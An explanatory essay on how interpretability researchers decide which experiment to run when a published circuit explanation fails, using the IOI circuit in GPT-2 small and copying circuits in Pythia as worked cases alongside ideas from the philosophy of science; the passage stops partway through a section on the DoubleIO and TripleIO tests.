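# Research taste in interpretability: choosing the next experiment when a circuit explanation fails

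## Circuit claims and the four kinds of experiment

Mechanistic interpretability researchers inspect and alter the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that produces, or is claimed to produce, a given behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information between them.

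A circuit explanation describes which components do a job and how they do it, so a researcher can use it to predict how a certain change to the input should change the output. Sometimes a prediction from a published circuit fails. The researcher then has several plausible accounts of what went wrong and must choose which single experiment to run next.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Researchers call that list the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, it has 768 entries. Each layer of the network works by adding to the list, so (leaving aside a rescaling step) the list after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

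$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the token and its position, and the other terms are what the layers so far have added.

$\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of a layer's attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and every earlier one, then copies transformed information from them in proportion to the weights. "Attending" to a token means giving it a high weight. Heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of an MLP block, which transforms the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final token into logits, which are scores for each token in its vocabulary. A higher score means that token is more likely to come next. An activation is a component's output on a particular input.

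GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### The IOI circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with names from a list of 100 single-token English first names.

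Their main measure was the logit difference: the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here Mary minus John. Logits work on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1. Over 100,000 sentences GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and it put the right name ahead 99.3% of the time. (The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gives weight to continuations that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those.)

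According to Wang and colleagues, the model in effect does three things:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They attributed this to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
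| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Same job as the duplicate-token heads, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
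| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names if somebody disables the name movers |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The S in S-Inhibition stands for the subject, John. These heads act on the name movers' queries, the part of a head's computation that determines where it attends.

The evidence for the name movers' role is fairly direct. They attend to the right name with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues also simulated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

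To check the circuit as a whole, they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average value, left all the MLP blocks running, and measured how well the model still did the task. This tests faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

### Four parts of a circuit claim

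A circuit claim has four parts to test: which components matter, what each one does, what algorithm they carry out together, and which inputs they do this on. Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

The list of components could be incomplete even if the heads have the roles in the table and the three steps and the range of sentences are right. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well after they removed any single MLP block except the first. When they removed all the blocks after the first together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model now favoured John. Removing eleven blocks at once may simply wreck the network, so this is weak evidence about any one of them. But if some of them do belong in the circuit, the list should include them.

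Networks that behave alike can also use different components, so a list of heads that is right for one can be wrong for another. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a second prompt with a different answer, and counted the set as sufficient if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two each. All six did the task with 98.9 to 99.8% accuracy. Across ten training runs of Pythia-160m, the smallest set they found ranged from one head to five.

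A role can be wrong when the component is right. The obvious guess about the S-Inhibition heads is that they pass on a name, something like "avoid John". They might instead pass on a position, "avoid the second name". Wang and colleagues separated the two signals and found both, with position the stronger. The logit difference came out at roughly

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Somebody who had claimed that these heads pass on only the name would have had the right four heads, the right algorithm and the right sentences, and would have missed most of what the heads do. Something milder happened to head 10.7. In 2022 it was a "negative name mover". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which uses the IOI circuit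 as a test bench, lists it as a copy-suppression head, following later work by McDougall and colleagues.

The algorithm is harder to pull apart from the roles, since it is mostly the roles put in order. Still, suppose that every head does what the table says but that the network never strictly removes a name. It only weakens each repeated name by some amount, then outputs whichever name has the most attention left. On an ordinary IOI sentence exactly one of the two names repeats, so removing and weakening both give "Mary", and no accuracy score on such sentences can tell them apart. (A sentence that repeats both names could, because strict removal would leave nothing to output.)

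The remaining issue is the range of inputs. The published claim covers two people with one-token names, in 15 templates. It could be entirely true of those prompts even if GPT-2 small does something quite different with three people or a two-token name. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that results from patching, one of the main methods behind such claims, always depend on a particular set of prompts and support no statement about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

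### Four kinds of experiment

**New inputs.** The simplest experiment changes the text and leaves the network alone. The researcher writes inputs for which the circuit claim implies a definite output, runs the model, and compares its output with the prediction. This tests whether the claim holds on those inputs. The most useful inputs come in counterfactual pairs, which differ in one controlled way so that the researcher can trace any difference in the model to that change. Heimersheim and Nanda give several for IOI. Replacing a name throughout changes who the people are but keeps the grammar, while writing "John and Mary" for "Mary and John" changes the order of the names but leaves John as the giver. New inputs alone cannot identify components. All six of the GPT-2-type models that He and colleagues compared would pass the same behavioural test.

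**Probing.** A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To test whether the information is present at one place in the network, a researcher records activations there over many inputs, labels each input with the property of interest, trains the probe to predict the label, and scores it on inputs not used in training. Researchers often take a high score to mean that the information can be extracted there, and a low score to mean that it is missing (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A high score does not show whether the network uses that information.

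In **activation patching**, the researcher runs the model on one input and saves an internal activation, then runs it on another input with the saved activation in place of the usual one, and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call the runs clean, corrupted and patched. The experiment tests whether the activation carries the difference between the two inputs. If both inputs end where a name should come next, whatever makes the model expect a name will be the same in both runs, so patching will not reveal it, however important it is.

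**Ablation.** Ablating a component means removing its contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its value on a random input. This tests whether the behaviour depends on the component. The choice of replacement can affect the results. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zeros, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name. The faithfulness test ablates everything except the circuit.

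### All four on one sentence

Go back to Mary, John and the drink. The numbers below are averages over many sentences of this kind.

To test new inputs, Wang and colleagues inserted a short extra sentence, such as "John had a good day", before the clause about giving. John now occurs three times and Mary once, so the algorithm still yields "Mary". The model's output matched this, with a logit difference of 3.64, compared with 3.55 without the insertion. When the extra sentence was about Mary instead, the logit difference fell to 1.23.

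A probe could look for the order of the two names at the final "to", just after layer 8, between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a single direction in the residual stream there that cleanly separates "Mary and John" sentences from "John and Mary" ones, so even a very simple probe should succeed. Makelov and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, could represent the indirect object, the subject and the name order at every location in the circuit, and edit each one separately. A probe for name order would therefore probably succeed in many places.

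It would also succeed in at least one place that doesn't determine the model's answer. The 2023 experiments covered the MLP block in layer 8, whose activations also separate the two name orders, but mostly along a direction that the block's output weights discard. When Makelov, Lange and Nanda replaced the block's whole activation with its value from the sentence with the names swapped, no answers flipped, and the model became slightly more confident in the right name.

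Patching the whole residual stream at the same point gave a very different result. The counterfactual pair was again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the same sentence beginning "When John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, but the patch flipped the answer to "John" in 54.8% of cases. The repeated name comes first in the swapped sentence, so the position signal in the patched activation encodes "avoid the first name", and the first name in the original sentence is Mary. Wang and colleagues had already narrowed this down to the four S-Inhibition heads. Patching only their outputs, from sentences with the names swapped in the same way, took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99.

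When Wang and colleagues ablated the same four heads in the circuit, the logit difference dropped to 0.24. It was 1.01 with only 8.10 of the four left in place and 0.43 with only 7.3, so the heads contribute unequally. Ablating the three name movers in the full model surprisingly reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated.

### Where taste comes in

The ablation alone would have shown that the S-Inhibition heads matter, but not that they pass on a position. A researcher who had run only the probe might have gone on to study the MLP block in layer 8. Choosing an experiment is harder just after a prediction has failed than in hindsight with a circuit this well mapped, because nobody yet knows which part of the claim is wrong. An experiment that would show that a component's role is wrong may be useless for detecting that the claim covers the wrong range of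 inputs.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher behind several of these experiments, defined research taste in 2025 as the intuitions and judgement that guide a researcher's decisions when there is no obvious right answer. He thinks people mostly learn it. Picking the next experiment after a failed prediction is that kind of decision, because the researcher gets the information that would settle it only after spending time on the experiment.

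Part of the decision can be calculated. He and colleagues used small pilot runs to predict how many interventions it would take to establish claims of the form "at most this many heads suffice". For 89% of the 220 claims they established, the actual number fell within the range they had registered beforehand. Such estimates are useful for planning experiments once somebody has written down the claim to test. But after a circuit explanation's prediction fails, most of the difficulty is in deciding which claim to write down.

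## Checking that the failed prediction is real

Before asking which part of a circuit claim is wrong, a researcher should check that the failed prediction is real. A prediction can fail because of the particular prompts, the metric, or the ablation method, even if the circuit claim is correct. Five checks catch most of these false alarms: repeating the test on new samples, changing the metric, changing the ablation method, evaluating the circuit at a different level, and running the same pipeline on a model with a known mechanism.

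### Rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, needed all five. They studied copying in Pythia, a family of open language models. Each prompt has five arbitrary words, a target word, ten filler words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The task takes the same computation whatever the words are. If one circuit does the copying, a search should find roughly the same circuit for rare words as for common ones.

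They sorted words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training text and added a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. For each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew three independent datasets per condition and extracted a circuit from each dataset, for a total of 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, tests the edges between components one at a time. It replaces each edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt and deletes the edge if the output barely changes. The corrupted prompts had random words in place of the five repeated words.

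The one-circuit prediction seemed to fail. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different conditions overlapped by only 37% on average (the edges two circuits share, divided by the edges in either). In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were consistently bigger. Circuits also transferred better from rare words to common words than the reverse. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of common-word prompts right, while circuits from the two more common bands got only 72% of rare-word prompts right. These results suggested that the models had extra mechanisms for rare words.

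### New samples

If the failed prediction concerns the model's output, the test can be repeated with very little compute by running the model on new prompts written from the same templates. Repeating a circuit search takes much more compute. The 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each.

Repeating the extraction showed that almost all of the apparent difference between rare and common words was noise in the search. Two Pythia-1.4b circuits for the same frequency band, extracted from different samples, overlapped by only 39%. Across the five models, circuits from the same band overlapped by just 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points more than circuits from different bands. That gap is statistically reliable, so a small difference between the bands remains to be explained.

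Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this kind of noise to its source. They measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They then ran complete circuit searches on 100 datasets resampled with replacement from the original. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. With entirely new datasets, the overlap was 0.79, which is odd because new data should also add sampling noise. Perhaps resampling lowers the overlap more because it repeats some prompts and drops others, which leaves less variety.

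Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. With ACDC on the Pythia models, that would take around 1,000 GPU-hours per condition, so it is realistic only for faster methods. The 0.8 threshold is also the wrong test of whether two mechanisms differ. None of the Pythia models reached it even within a band, yet circuits from different samples of the same band did equally well on each other's test data (accuracy ratios of 0.99 to 1.02). Three repeats are a more sensible minimum, or five for models above a billion parameters, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend.

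Some of the noise comes from the scoring method and is avoidable. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how a popular gradient method weights its measurements, and the circuits it found on new samples then overlapped at least as much as before.

The repeat should change the samples and nothing else. Wu and colleagues also found that, for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fall into two groups whose circuits share almost no edges. A researcher who changes the template while "repeating" a test has run a different experiment. (Whether the two groups really use different mechanisms is less certain, because low overlap is also what misled people about rare words. But almost no overlap is much starker than 37% against 39%.)

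### A different metric

Overlap compares lists of edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues next compared what the edges do, using circuits they already had.

They started from the edges that appeared in all five conditions. Alone, this universal core kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions:

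$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own band}}$$

If the edges helped mainly with rare words, this ratio would be far below 1. It ranged from 0.81 in Pythia-70m to 0.97 in Pythia-1.4b. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points elsewhere, while the same number of random edges raised it by one point. A looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters.

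The likely explanation is redundancy. When several routes through the network can do the same job, a search that deletes edges one by one has to keep at least one of them, and small differences between prompts can affect which ones remain.

In another test, which didn't use the extracted circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final token with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer, so the result is mainly evidence that answers have the same format in every band, and weaker evidence of how the model found them.

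Faithfulness scores can mislead because they are ratios. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.00 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, while the circuit's is 3.50 and 0.51. The circuit is off by 0.50 both times, but its faithfulness is 87.5% on the first prompt and 5,100% on the second, which averages to about 2,594%. If you average the logit differences before dividing, you get exactly 100%, because the two errors have opposite signs and cancel.

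Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit scored substantially higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages than when they averaged first, as the published method does. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues later traced such extremes to division by a number near zero. The prompts with the worst ratios tended to have small raw errors.

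The remedy is to report the raw error next to the ratio, which takes no extra work. Wu and colleagues conclude that variation between prompts is largely benign, which seems right for the extremes. But Miller and colleagues also found that the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few extreme values cannot produce that spread.

Pooling data across models can also mislead. In the pooled data from all five Pythia models, a circuit's size and its share of universal edges correlate at 0.96, but the average correlation within a single model is 0.01.

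### A different ablation method

The published faithfulness of the IOI circuit, 87%, came from replacing whole heads with average values at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues varied these choices, ablating heads or single edges, using averages or values from a random prompt, and doing so at particular positions or at all of them. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Averaging over more prompts also raised the score. They also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

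Trying a second ablation method takes only another batch of model runs, and it catches failures caused by the replacement values. But the methods can disagree without either being wrong. Ablating with zeros also removes the constant signal that a name comes next, which ablating with averages preserves. Miller and colleagues therefore advise using zeros if the circuit is supposed to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages if it isn't.

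The check is much less useful when the second method breaks the model. After the transfer test, a small part of the rare-word anomaly remained. Edges specific to a band helped that band 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, a significant difference in all five models. With zero ablation, the difference fell to at most 1.2 points, and Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that their original ablation method had probably produced it. But zero ablation also pushed the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for a difference to show. With mean ablation, the difference was no longer significant, but in those three models it grew to about 5 to 7 points, which looks more like a noisy measurement than a vanished effect.

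They were more careful with a second task, subject–verb agreement. One model showed a significant own-band advantage under the original method but not under the alternatives. They compared the methods directly and found no reliable difference, so they did not call the advantage an artefact.

### A different level of evaluation

Researchers can evaluate a circuit at two levels. **Edge-level** evaluation keeps only the circuit's connections and feeds corrupted values through all the others. **Source-level** evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one in the circuit.

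In a toy network, an early head A sends information to a later head B and directly to the output. B and an MLP block C also write to the output. We ignore how A and C read the prompt. The full model's logit difference is 4.0, and a search returns the circuit A → B → output.

| Connection | In the circuit? | Contribution to the logit difference | Edge-level | Source-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → output | Yes | 1.0 | Kept | Kept |
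| A → output | No | 2.5 | Corrupted | Kept |
| C → output | No | 0.5 | Corrupted | Corrupted |
| **Faithfulness** | | | **25%** | **88%** |

The circuit misses the main route, but at source level it looks nearly complete, because A's direct connection stays open.

The effect in the Pythia models was just as large. The universal core scored between 51% and 99% accuracy at source level, compared with 12% to 62% at edge level. The inflation grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. If one researcher publishes a source-level score for a circuit and another finds that the circuit fails badly at edge level, the change of level alone could account for the failure.

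Edge-level scores can also be higher than head-level scores. When Miller and colleagues moved the IOI circuit from whole heads to edges, its faithfulness rose, and the median for the version closest to the original hypothesis was well over 100%. A connection outside the circuit can carry evidence against the right answer, so cutting it can improve the score. Scores above 100% are possible with logit difference but not with accuracy, which Bayat Makou and colleagues used. Miller and colleagues recommend testing what the claim specifies, which means edges if it lists edges and particular token positions if it names them.

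Both evaluations need only model runs, and Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit library makes edge-level patching fast. Testing every complete path from input to output is often infeasible because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### A model with a known mechanism

Every check so far has relied on the same kind of instrument. If the pipeline could not detect separate mechanisms, it would have found none for rare words even if they existed.

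Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, described this problem in the early search for gravitational waves. A good detector gives the right results, but physicists needed a good detector to know what those results were. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, dates the idea to a 1975 paper and its name, the experimenter's regress, to 1985.

The physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves about a thousand times more often than general relativity implied. Six other experiments found nothing. According to Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, the critics had good reasons to trust their own results. They exchanged data and analysis programs, and tried Weber's preferred analysis on their own data. They also calibrated their detectors by injecting acoustic pulses of known energy, which their method detected and Weber's did not.

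Collins replies that calibration need not have settled the matter, because Weber could have denied that an artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that this experiment was not at all typical of physics. Collins's objection may apply more to interpretability, since people can reasonably doubt that a small artificial network resembles a large trained one.

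The cleanest calibration models come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Even in these models, the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the zero-ablation circuit. Replacing it with the value from another input leaves the information intact, so the edge can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that use values from other inputs against the zero-ablation circuit, and the methods seemed to fall short. All three performed perfectly when compared with the circuit for the type of ablation they used.

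Tracr models are also unrealistic, as most of their weights are zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out known circuits. During training they made the same activation swaps in the network and in the target program, and penalised any difference in the results. They also penalised the network whenever a swap outside the intended circuit changed its answer. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network. The models are free to download, and training one took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

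Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on these models will also fail on large ones, but that passing proves little because each model does only one simple task. Their claim about failure is too strong. They found that gradients in these models are unusually small, possibly because of the training, and that this could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might do better on an ordinary network. Replacing components outside the intended circuits with zeros also had some effect, so the "known" mechanisms may be incomplete.

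As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. This confirmed that the six models used separate mechanisms for the two rules, and the researchers then ran the usual pipeline on them.

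The pipeline detected the difference every time. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The pipeline can evidently detect a separation as clean as that between attention heads and MLP blocks, but it might miss a subtler one inside a large pretrained model. Bayat Makou and colleagues say the control does not cover naturally occurring mechanisms.

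The paper lists other limits. The study covers one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation, with only three samples per condition. The transfer test would probably miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 accuracy points, depending on the model. ACDC also keeps or deletes an edge at all token positions at once, so the circuits for two bands could look alike even if they use the same edge at different positions. The broad transfer reappeared on subject–verb agreement, with efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99, but circuits for rarer words were not systematically larger, and the lopsided transfer reversed in four of the five models.

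Repeating the search with a different method can partly substitute for a control and takes fewer resources. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence for two totally different physical systems to produce the same false pattern, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* endorses his argument. A gradient-based search of the Pythia models chose quite different edges from ACDC and also found no consistent own-band advantage. However, both methods estimate the effects of patching, so they could share some errors.

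### When to stop checking

No standard threshold exists. *High-Dimensional Statistics (2026)*, a review of open problems in statistics, notes that researchers have no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. A reasonable working rule is to accept an anomaly when all of these hold:

- It is clearly larger than the variation among at least three repeats.
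- It appears in the raw score as well as in any ratio.
- It holds under the ablation method and the level of evaluation that the claim implies.
- The same pipeline gives the right answer on a model with a known mechanism, ideally for an effect of similar size.

The anomaly doesn't have to survive every ablation method, because different methods can test different claims. The last check can usually wait if the effect is large, such as a logit difference that changes sign on every new batch of prompts. That check takes the most work and matters most when the effect is small or the experiment finds no difference.

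Researchers should fix the settings before they see the results. Weber's critics accused him of adjusting his detection threshold to maximise his signal, which he denied. Franklin notes that two of the critics used simulations to show that such adjustments could create a signal. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC's deletion threshold using only the control condition and set the criteria for their two-rule test in advance.

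By this rule, nobody should accept that Pythia has a separate copying mechanism for rare words. But one difference did hold up: the models settled on their final predictions later for rare words than for common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this by converting the residual stream to logits after each layer, as if that layer were the last. The models settled 61–72% of the way through the network for common words and 78–90% for rare words. The delay appeared in all five models and persisted with a more carefully calibrated conversion. The researchers do not know what causes it.

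## Finding which part of the claim failed

If those checks don't explain the failed prediction, something in the researcher's account of the network is wrong, but the result alone doesn't show which part. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in the early twentieth century, and philosophers now call it Duhem's problem.

### Duhem's problem

A claim rarely predicts anything by itself. The researcher also needs auxiliary assumptions, which are whatever the test takes for granted besides the claim. If $H$ is the claim, $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the auxiliary assumptions and $E$ is the predicted result, then

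$$(H \text{ and } A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) \Rightarrow E$$

If $E$ doesn't happen, at least one item on the left is false. Logic lets the researcher blame any of them.

Duhem thought that scientists settle such cases by "good sense", which sounds a lot like research taste. Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, object that good sense gives scientists no criteria to follow and no way to justify their choice. They agree with Duhem that logic alone can't solve the problem. But scientists usually have other information, such as which assumptions have passed independent tests, and most of the solutions the paper reviews depend on adding information of that kind.

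Interpretability researchers often leave the auxiliary assumptions unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three behind activation patching: the components under study account for every causal pathway, patching doesn't switch on normally dormant parallel circuits, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of 30 interpretability papers, but the coders read only abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the body of a paper. Better evidence comes from a smaller audit, in which one coder searched the main text of ten papers and also found no such section, although six of them, including the IOI paper, discussed some assumptions in passing.

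### Diagnosis, then redesign

Lindley Darden, a philosopher of biology, treats an anomaly as a doctor treats a symptom or a programmer treats a bug. The scientist first finds the component that may be failing and then redesigns it. As Dietrich and Honenberger summarise it, her procedure has five steps:

1. Reproduce the anomalous result.
2. Locate the parts of the theory that could be responsible.
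3. Generate alternative hypotheses.
4. Choose among them.
5. Ask whether the winner changes the theory or only marks out a special case.

One of her examples comes from early genetics. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported that crosses between hybrid yellow mice gave about 2.55 yellow offspring for every non-yellow one, instead of the 3 that Mendel's theory predicted. He also couldn't obtain any pure-breeding yellow mice. Cuénot proposed that "yellow" germ cells avoid combining with each other. Thomas Hunt Morgan proposed that germ cells are never purely of one type. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little proposed that embryos with two yellow factors die, which also fitted the small number of young in Cuénot's crosses. Their explanation contradicted only an unstated assumption of the theory, that all offspring are equally likely to survive.

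Darden later watched scientists do this with an unsolved problem. In 1994 she spent five months in Joshua Lederberg's molecular genetics laboratory at Rockefeller University. The group expected a gene to mutate more often while the cell is transcribing it (copying it into RNA), because transcription opens up the DNA. They switched on a bacterial gene with the chemical IPTG and added EMS, which causes mutations. They found no consistent increase in the gene's mutation rate.

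Darden and Cook describe how the group looked for the fault. Michael Cook, a researcher there, reduced the reasoning behind the prediction to four sentences:

- Transcription opens DNA.
- EMS mutates DNA.
- IPTG induces transcription.
- EMS has better access to open DNA than to closed DNA.

He then changed each sentence in three ways: by denying it, by replacing one of its terms, and by adding a clause beginning "Yes, but". This gave twelve candidate explanations. Denying that IPTG induces transcription, for example, led the group to suspect that glucose in the experiment was keeping the gene switched off. Another candidate was "EMS mutates DNA. Yes, but repair enzymes fix the damage." Darden and Cook call the approach modular anomaly resolution.

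The procedure is not fully mechanical. Some of the twelve sentences made no sense, and the method could produce "something else opens DNA" but could not suggest what that something might be. The result also depends on how the scientist words the original sentences. The experiments to choose among the candidates were still running when Darden and Cook wrote, so the case is evidence that the method produces a good list of candidates, but not that it identifies the right one. Darden makes a similarly modest general claim in *Strategies for Anomaly Resolution* (2009), that such strategies give plausible but not infallible results.

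Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend Darden's work on discovery strategies to interpretability researchers, though it doesn't fit the field perfectly. Dietrich and Honenberger point out that a modular approach may fail when the parts of a system are densely interconnected, and a network with backup heads is a fair example of such a system. They also complain that Darden looks for the fault in the theory first, when it may be in the experiment. The experiment was partly at fault in the IOI circuit's best-documented anomaly.

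### Repeating both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on sentences that its algorithm shouldn't be able to handle. They compared ordinary sentences with two variants that repeat both names:

- **Base IOI:** the usual sentence about John, Mary and the drink
- **DoubleIO:** the same, but with the words "Mary was happy" added before the part about the drink
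- **TripleIO:** the same as DoubleIO, with "Mary sat on a bench" added as well, so that Mary occurs three times and John twice

On DoubleIO, removing the repeated names leaves no name to output. TripleIO is even harder. Nainani and colleagues interpret the algorithm here as suppressing the most frequent name, in which case the network should answer "John".

They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference for the full model and for the published circuit under mean ablation.

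| | Base IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

There are two anomalies in this table, and they call for different explanations.

**The model still predicts Mary over John.** The average logit difference of 2.118 means odds of about 8 to 1, or 89%. Nainani and colleagues write that the model predicts Mary over John about 89% of the time, but they converted that figure from the average logit difference, so the share of prompts on which Mary has the higher logit could be different. The measurement involved no ablation, so the result counts against the algorithm and can't be explained by the ablation method.

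**The circuit outscores the model.** On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference is more than two and a half times the model's. The rest of the network could be lowering the model's score, but a circuit that explains the model's behaviour should score about the same as the model. Measuring the circuit's score requires ablating everything else, so the evaluation is an obvious possible cause of the gap.

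Wang and colleagues had run nearly the same test in 2022. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, and the logit difference fell to 1.23. They tested only the full model, so they couldn't have noticed the second anomaly.

Nainani and colleagues didn't follow Darden and Cook's procedure, but it works well on their results. The left column below lists the prediction's assumptions, and the middle column lists changes to them, one at a time.

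| Taken for granted | Changed version | Anomaly it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| The duplicate-token heads mark every repeated name equally | They mark John more strongly | The model still prefers Mary |
| The S-Inhibition heads suppress every marked name | They mainly suppress the name repeated last | The model still prefers Mary |
| The name movers copy whichever name is left | They also favour the name that occurs most often | The model still prefers Mary |
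| The rest of the network adds little | It lowers Mary's score when she is repeated | The circuit outscores the model |
| Ablation removes nothing that matters | It removes the signal that Mary is repeated | The circuit outscores the model |

The existing results count against the idea that the name movers favour the most frequent name. If they did, the model's preference for Mary should grow with each extra mention, but it shrank. The idea about the name repeated last is still open, because John's last mention comes after Mary's in every example.

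### Why the circuit outscored the model

Nainani and colleagues first checked whether the heads still performed the same functions. Each head in the circuit is supposed to attend to a particular token, so they measured how much its attention to that token changed between the base prompts and the new ones, both in the circuit and in the full model.

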